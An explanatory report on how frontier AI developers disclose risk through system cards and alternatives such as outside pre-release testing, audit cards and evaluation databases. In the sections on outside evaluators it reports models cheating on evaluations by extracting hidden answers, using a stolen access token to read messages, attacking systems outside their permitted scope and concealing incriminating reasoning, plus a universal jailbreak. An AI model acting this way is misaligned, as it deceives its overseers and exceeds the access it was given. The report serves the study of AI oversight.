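# Alternatives to system cards for disclosing frontier AI risk, and the evidence for them

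## What system cards are and what risk disclosure is for

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards come with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers usually publish one when they release a new model, and some call it a model card. The developer typically runs most of the tests itself and decides what to leave out of the card.

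Other instruments change one or more of those arrangements. Outside evaluators can test a model before its public release. A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, or a periodic risk report that covers all its models. Evaluators can work inside the company for some weeks with nearly the same access as an employee. Auditors can check the company's claims against a standard, and legislators can require reports. Advocates of each instrument expect it to inform regulators and the public better than a system card does, but the evidence for this varies widely.

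*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. During training, the developer saves periodic copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. The developer may also make a "helpful-only" variant without the safeguards that lead the ordinary model to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluation is a test with set tasks and a scoring rule. Red-teaming is a less structured exercise in which people, often specialists in weapons or hacking, try to get harmful help from the model or defeat its safeguards. A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which the developer has promised some response.

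Internal use begins when the company's own staff use the model for research, coding or operations, often well before release. Release gives outsiders access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send the model requests and receive answers without holding a copy of it. Outside evaluators usually work through an API too. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published.

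### From model card to system card

System cards grew out of a much smaller document, the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in a paper presented at a conference in January 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, summarises what their template covers: basic information, intended and foreseeable unintended uses, performance broken down by affected group and setting, a description of the training and test data, and ethical caveats. The template best suited readers who were about to use a model and might use it for the wrong purpose.

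In February 2022 Meta argued that documenting models individually left out too much, because a product usually combines several. The same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and help to rank posts in another. Meta therefore introduced the system card, which describes how the whole system performs a task. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta went on to publish 22 system cards for systems behind Facebook and Instagram, written for general users.

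Frontier developers' cards still describe uses and limitations, but much of the space now goes to whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it could act against its developer's intentions. The terminology has not fully settled. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction from "model card" to "system card" on one page, but a later entry refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

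No common standard determined what system cards contained. NTIA noted that Meta gave a percentage breakdown of training sources for its first LLaMA model, but for LLaMA 2 said only that it used a new mix of public data. Length varies just as much. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned tests but withheld the results.

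### A card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a recent example from the long end of that range. Its capability results place the model near the top of the company's line. On many evaluations, including every cyber evaluation in the card, the model matches or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier to vetted users only. The two models differ only modestly in chemistry and biology.

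Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1. For cybersecurity, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), so its filters also block some harmless work. In practice, the system reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

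Some of the results are unflattering. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, acting on its own through software tools, without the extra safeguards the company applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Reporting such results makes the card more than advertising. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), has a different emphasis, and its safety paragraph begins with the best scores of any model to date on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour.

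Anthropic makes the threshold decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for catastrophic risks. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (the CB-1 threshold) but not with novel ones (CB-2). It also judges that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own research. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. It refers readers to its separate August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning.

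Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. METR (2026) reports that it worked unpaid, had API access for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The card says that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", which could be true even if the testing was fairly limited.

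### From a score to a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, lets a reader trace a single result through to a release. The numbers below are for Mythos 5.1, to which Anthropic later compared Opus 5.5.

The measurement consists of two long virology tasks in which the model works through how to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic had decided to treat any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. It also scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. The model did worse on a third test, in which it had to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, and even the "low concern" mark requires all ten. Anthropic intends to drop that test because it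 doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work biologically.

The next step is to judge whether the model crosses the CB-1 threshold, which has no numerical cutoff. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Scoring above 0.80 on a virology task does not establish that. Anthropic weighed the whole set of tests, concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, and treated the model as having crossed it.

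Because of that treatment, Anthropic applied the protections it attaches to CB-1, including real-time conversation filters, controls on who may get an exemption, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against model theft. It then released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with the stricter safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, with looser ones. Crossing the threshold set the terms of release but did not prevent it. Since Anthropic already treated earlier models as CB-1, a score of 0.78 would probably have led to the same outcome.

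The CB-2 decision was more consequential and relied more on people's opinions. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also listed weaknesses it had found, such as a shortage of new ideas and errors that only an expert would catch, and concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2. Three weeks later, it cited several of the same weaknesses when it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2. Outsiders can follow this reasoning but cannot repeat the assessment, because the conversations behind the ratings are kept private for safety reasons.

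### Who reads these documents

Regulators have to decide whether a company is keeping its commitments and whether to investigate. The Mozilla Foundation told NTIA that model cards can give regulators a starting point for these decisions. Researchers want to know whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures, so they need the test conditions and the failures as well as the scores.

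Business customers have narrower concerns. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, describe firms using the stated intended use to check whether a system fits their purpose, the performance figures to decide where a person must review its output, and the known limitations to decide what guardrails to add. The 1 September card devotes about 40 of its roughly 210 pages to capability benchmarks, many of them for coding and office work, which are more useful to these customers than to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues add two more audiences, investors and insurers, who must price the risk.

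Members of the public have to decide whether to use a product and whether to support stricter rules. Long technical documents help this audience least. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that model cards and system cards are important but "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". A shorter card would suit the public better but would be less useful to researchers. A regulator may also need information that no public document should contain, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard.

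### Six questions for comparing the instruments

Because the readers differ so much, "more transparency" is a poor yardstick. Six questions make a better one, and they apply to every instrument.

| Question | Answer for the Opus 5.5 card |
|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Anthropic, with a summary drafted by METR |
| What could the writer see? | Anthropic: its own models, data and staff. METR: the model through an API, for ten business days |
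| When does it appear? | On the day of release |
| Who checks it? | Outsiders tested parts of the model; METR's work did not verify any threshold |
| Who may read it? | Anyone |
| What must follow from it? | The safeguards that Anthropic's own policy attaches to a threshold, plus any legal duties |

An author's access is easy to neglect, but it needs to be assessed separately from independence, because an independent author with little access may know less than a developer with an interest in the outcome. A report published on release day comes too late to influence the release, and any risk from internal use starts even earlier. A document can also be accurate, early and public without obliging anyone to act on it. Some laws now require developers to publish such documents, but a requirement to publish does not by itself oblige them to act on the contents.

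### What counts as evidence

Field experiments offer the strongest evidence about disclosure and inspection because researchers randomly assign firms or inspectors to different rules and can therefore attribute differences in outcomes to the rules. The experiments were in other industries, and whether their results apply to a handful of AI companies is a matter of judgment.

Researchers can also score many cards against one checklist. The scores reflect only what developers publish, not what they know and leave out.

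Documented findings are single cases in which an instrument revealed something specific. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. A case like this shows that outside testers can find such behaviour, but not how often they do or whether the developer would have reported it anyway.

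The rest is argument, often by analogy. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because other industries have done badly when companies checked their own work. They base their proposals on current practice in AI and on lessons from those industries. The reasoning is plausible, though several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR.

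A direct comparison of two disclosure methods would apply both to the same company and record which findings came from only one. An unplanned comparison at Anthropic comes close. In its card for the Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR staff, who worked at the company with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, estimated a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of models that Anthropic had not yet released. The card's figure lies within METR's interval, so the difference does not prove that the card was wrong. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published text, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens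 with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

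## What studies of system cards have found

### Who ran the tests

System cards mostly report the developer's own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that ran it, and from there to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card.

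The same outside evaluators work with several developers. METR, for instance, tested both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Some evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation as a whole relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

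Funding for evaluators comes disproportionately from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some clustering would occur by chance in any field with few funders, but the researchers found significantly more concentration than chance allocation would produce. They could trace only the money that evaluators and funders disclose, and even a fairly open evaluator discloses selectively. For example, Epoch AI, a research non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, lists only donations of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. The largest recent entry is about $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

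The 68% figure means that for about two-thirds of the evaluations in these cards, readers have only the developer's account of how the test went. None of these findings shows how good the evaluations were. A count gives a short multiple-choice test the same weight as METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5. An internal test may be more demanding than an external one, because the developer has unrestricted access to its own model. A shared funder also doesn't prove that evaluators reach the conclusions the funder would like.

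### What developers leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied how much detail developers give when they report something. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, such as academic papers and leaderboards. They looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

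Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention such as "We check for X", a 2 meant concrete results with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. In a regression, developers' reports scored lower than third-party evaluations on all seven subjects.

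The sampling method probably widens that gap. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for peer-reviewed evaluations of each subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. A developer's report, however, stayed in the sample even if it covered none of the subjects and scored zero throughout. The low average for developers is the more reliable finding because it does not depend on the comparison.

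Company averages varied widely. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Mistral 0.32. Anthropic averaged 0.51 and scored zero on both environmental cost and labour, even though it publishes some of the longest cards.

Environmental reporting declined most clearly, from an average score of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in full for its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The average across all seven subjects did rise from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025, but the sample includes only 11 models from the third quarter.

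People cite figures from both versions of the paper. The first, which Reuel and colleagues posted in November 2025, had fewer post-release sources than the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

| | November 2025 version | 2026 conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer release reports | 186 | 186 |
| Post-release sources | 183 | 248 |
| Post-release sources that are entirely third-party | 152 | 211 |
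| Average score, developers | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Average score, third parties | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Developer reports that cover data and moderation labour | 12.12% | 8.06% |

Both versions reach the same conclusions. The later version's abstract describes all 248 sources as third-party, but 17 contain only developers' own results and another 20 contain both developer and third-party results.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for commercial and non-profit model developers. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". A third said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews cannot establish how common these motives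 are. But technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the decline in environmental reporting, since the same companies used to report the figures.

How far this carries over to catastrophic risk is uncertain. The researchers left out joint reports with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), because those deal with subjects such as biological weapons. They also scored how much detail was given and did not judge whether the tests were sound. The paper discloses that some co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the sample.

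The study also identifies information that outsiders cannot supply. Academics can test a released model for bias without anyone's permission, but they need figures from the developer to estimate the energy used in training or to find out how many people labelled the data and in which countries.

### Results that do not support the conclusion

In 2025 critics argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to justify the companies' conclusions, even when the reports were detailed. All three companies published results from tests for dangerous capabilities and concluded that particular models fell below the level of concern, but they mostly did not explain how they reached that conclusion from the results or what results would have changed it.

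OpenAI's biology tests for its o3 model were the critics' main example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with known biological weapons, an ability it classed as high risk. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test close to saturation, meaning it could hardly distinguish better models any more. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI still placed the model below the high-risk threshold and did not explain why. The results gave readers no reason to rule out that o3 could help a novice build a weapon, though they did not prove that it could, since answering questions is very different from laboratory work.

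The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice biology tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its level of concern and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe. The critics accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to fit its conclusion, even though the company had not published its thresholds.

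A second complaint concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker and therefore safer. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet on part of a set of AI research tasks, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same version. After Meta ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in one of its models, other researchers used better elicitation to raise the model's score on one group of tests from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind found the problem in its own work, where counting several attempts raised a model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72. The critics chose these cases because they were bad, so they are not evidence of how much a typical card understates a model's abilities.

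All these models are now well behind the frontier, and some cards have improved since. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons, whereas the claim about o3 was made without any. Readers can dispute those reasons, but outsiders still cannot see the evidence behind the experts' ratings.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The cards' safety sections frequently give general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" without naming the test, the failures that occurred or the conditions under which the safeguards weaken, so nobody can reproduce the claim. The researchers also counted safety-related keywords and found that the number depended much more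 on who had made the model than on how many people used it. Keyword counts are a crude way to judge a safety section, but the result suggests that wide use puts little pressure on developers to document a model better.

### Missing cards

Some developers publish no card at all. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (July 2026) checked 14 popular image and video generators for public cards and found none for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. Among the generators that did have cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers caution that a company may have safeguards it has not documented. These generators are specialised products rather than the general-purpose models that most frontier rules address, but members of the public use them, and the risk to children is well known.

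Developers also publish some of their evidence after releasing a model, so a customer or regulator who reads only the release-day card will miss it. The social-impact study includes 37 post-release sources that contain developers' own results.

### Proposals to repair the card

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for reporting evaluations, intended to supply missing context. Each report would cover who ran the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It would also include a justification of the methods, along with their assumptions and limitations. All of this could go into an existing system card.

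Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much evaluators disclosed, using a scale from 0 to 2. The reports did reasonably well at describing what was tested (1.25) and how (1.15). They did badly on access and resources (0.35), and worst on "integrity", which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Twelve of the 20 gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Scores varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

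All seven reports in the sample from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and AISI) scored zero on integrity. Although the evaluators were independent of the developer, they did not explain how they were selected and who paid. Some of this can be disclosed briefly, as METR did when it stated its terms for the Opus 5.5 tests.

An audit card mainly helps readers decide how far to trust a conclusion, but does not let them check it. Under the scoring, a report could earn full marks even if nobody had reviewed the work, as long as it stated and justified this. Staufer and colleagues also accept that developers may redact sensitive details.

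*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that puts published results from leaderboards, papers and developers into one format. The database breaks each headline score down into its parts. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of a particular version of the benchmark, as reported by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The database also flags missing test settings and shows whether a result came from the developer or from someone else.

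The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. This criterion is strict, and the figure covers the whole public record, not just frontier system cards. Tests reported by both a developer and a third party are more informative about developers. For those tests, third parties provided 16.6% of these settings and developers provided none.

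Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results reported by only one party, so readers can seldom compare two accounts. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences may come from different test settings rather than errors, but readers cannot tell which without knowing the settings.

According to Founders Pledge, a charitable funder that gave the project $63,000, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the database's data format. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group that runs the database, enters only published results and leaves missing scores blank rather than estimating them. This is sound practice for a public record, but it means the database cannot reveal tests that developers kept to themselves. Even with every field filled in, it would provide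 little information about private biological tests, which outsiders cannot rerun.

Outside peer review would go further by examining a card's argument as well as its form. Advocates want specialists to check whether each new card's conclusions follow from its premises. Reviewers would also look for other explanations of a good result, such as a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. When a developer has used someone else's benchmark, they would ask its creators how they interpret the score. The 2025 critique was an informal version of such a review, and its cases of poor elicitation show what reviewers can find when they can repeat a test.

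Reviewers need time and material, and advocates of review expect both to become scarcer as companies release models faster and keep more of their methods secret. A review can establish that an argument is weak on the published evidence, but not whether the unpublished transcripts would adequately support it, unless the developer shows them to someone outside the company.

Harsh reviews could also discourage disclosure. If critics attack a company for a flawed card but ignore a rival that published nothing, both companies have an incentive to withhold information. Advocates therefore want reviewers to name the companies that have not disclosed the same information, so that they face criticism too.

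### The case for keeping cards

Despite these faults, a system card has advantages that a better instrument might lack. Anyone can read it, and it usually comes out when people first have to decide whether to use the model. It covers that specific model, though it may reveal little about earlier checkpoints that staff had already been using. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, regards cards as a best practice for transparency. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparative reading of such documents, argues that they are no longer minor supplements to technical papers and have become part of how a model is made "publicly answerable".

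Most of the research described above gives this modest support. Outside researchers could not have counted the internal tests in 75 cards if the developers had sent the cards to a regulator in confidence. Critics could attack OpenAI's reasoning about o3 because OpenAI had published the awkward results alongside its conclusion.

Developers sometimes publish findings that count against them. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at a low rate, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices with biological weapons.

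Such admissions are weaker evidence of candour than they seem. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers choose which findings to feature in their cards, and argues that they have used somewhat frightening capability results to their advantage. Saying that a model might help with a weapon also suggests that it is very capable. The refusal rate for Opus 5.5 is harder to explain as publicity, because it makes the model look careless rather than powerful.

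## Testing by outside evaluators before release

When outside evaluators test a model before its release, the developer no longer chooses all the tests. Besides METR, these evaluators include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology; and government bodies such as the UK's AISI.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gives three reasons to invite outside evaluators. They can repeat the developer's tests or review its reasoning, try their own methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. Repeating a test is most useful when a result falls just short of a threshold. But the evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to obtain. In the three main cases below,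 the evaluators used their own methods.

The practice is a few years old. METR dates its first evaluation, of GPT-4 and Claude, to March 2023. AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure. The models were already public, so the exchange could not inform their release, but it showed that direct rivals could agree on access.

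### From agreement to publication

Outside testing before release depends on the developer's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. The developer and evaluator agree on what access the evaluator gets, for how long, and what it may publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, but warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

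Outside evaluators usually have little time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of policy at the evaluator Palisade Research says that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work, but got four. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of the same model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

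Hurried tests tend to understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI experiment in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved results on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget. Some single test runs now take days. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. An evaluator with four days would have little time to study such a result and run the test again with better tools.

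Evaluators often report a weakness to the developer first, so that the company can fix it before attackers learn of it. When AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got past the safeguards on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Safeguards evidently became harder to break, but the figure does not separate the effect of AISI's findings from that of the companies' own work.

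Publication is the last step in outside testing, and it sometimes happens after the release. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but its findings appeared two weeks after the model went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Until then, customers had to decide without the findings whether to use the model.

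### What each level of access allows

Evaluators' access limits the questions they can answer. Raw reasoning is the text a model writes before it answers, which users generally do not see in full. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the values the model computes from them as it processes an input.

| Access | What an evaluator can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
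| The finished model, through an API | What a customer could get from it, and how well the safeguards resist attack | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| A version without refusals or filters | The most harmful help the model can give | How easily a real user could obtain that help |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model noticed the test, or planned to cheat or mislead | Whether the text reflects what drives the behaviour |
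| Weights and activations | Whether further training brings out a hidden ability, and whether internal signals match the visible behaviour | What the internal signals mean |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had every type of access in the table except the last. But evaluators of the same model do not always get the same access. Apollo Research could not see Sol's raw reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it later studied Astra's raw reasoning.

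Raw reasoning may also be losing its value as evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. This strengthens an older argument for letting evaluators look inside the model. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) favoured this kind of access because it can help explain why a model behaves as it does, whereas inputs and outputs show only the behaviour. With access to activations, an evaluator could try to suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model then behaves worse.

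Developers have a good reason to hesitate before giving outside evaluators deeper access, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for deeper access and discuss how to protect both sides when evaluators work remotely. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a private test, the questions may end up in the training data, and later scores would then mean little.

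### Letting selected users go first

A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. The main argument for staged release in cybersecurity is that defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get a similar tool.

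Early users also bring real work and real software, and they may use the model for far longer than an evaluator can. OpenAI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that such use might reveal rare misbehaviour. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra would have continued them. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the continuations, about one in 1,600, as serious misbehaviour. In one case, Astra had taken a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. At that rate, an evaluator with a few hundred runs would probably have seen no flagged cases.

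Vetted organisations are poor substitutes for criminals and will seldom try as persistently to break the safeguards. They report the problems they find to the developer, and the public learns of those problems only if someone publishes them.

### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the network as small and weakly defended. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in April and 6 of 10 in May. Tech Jack Solutions reports both rates but calls them unconfirmed because it could not open AISI's page.

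Ten runs are too few to show that the model improved. If its true success rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence that it could complete the attack at all is much stronger.

These rates are more useful for comparing companies, as they do not show that AISI discovered something Anthropic had missed or left out of its card. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. A developer can put a rival's published scores in its card, but the comparison is fairer when one evaluator runs the same private test on both models.

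AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The simulation had no security staff to respond to the attack, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than it intended.

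### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were fully simulated and took place before release, with the filters against cyber misuse switched off.

OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in its card on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published its report. The card gave a rate of 60 in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, but the two figures may come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so the gap does not prove that the card understated the problem.

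The card's account of AISI's test had no figure for Sol, and this omission matters more. OpenAI's overview presented Astra as better aligned than Sol, its predecessor, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own test, which planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's independent test, Astra went out of bounds more often than Sol, but a reader of the card could learn only that Astra sometimes did so. AISI may not have had the Sol figure by 3 September, so this is not evidence that OpenAI withheld it.

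### METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

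| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

None of these rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. A similar problem had arisen earlier, when METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successful runs.

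METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so this outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own data.

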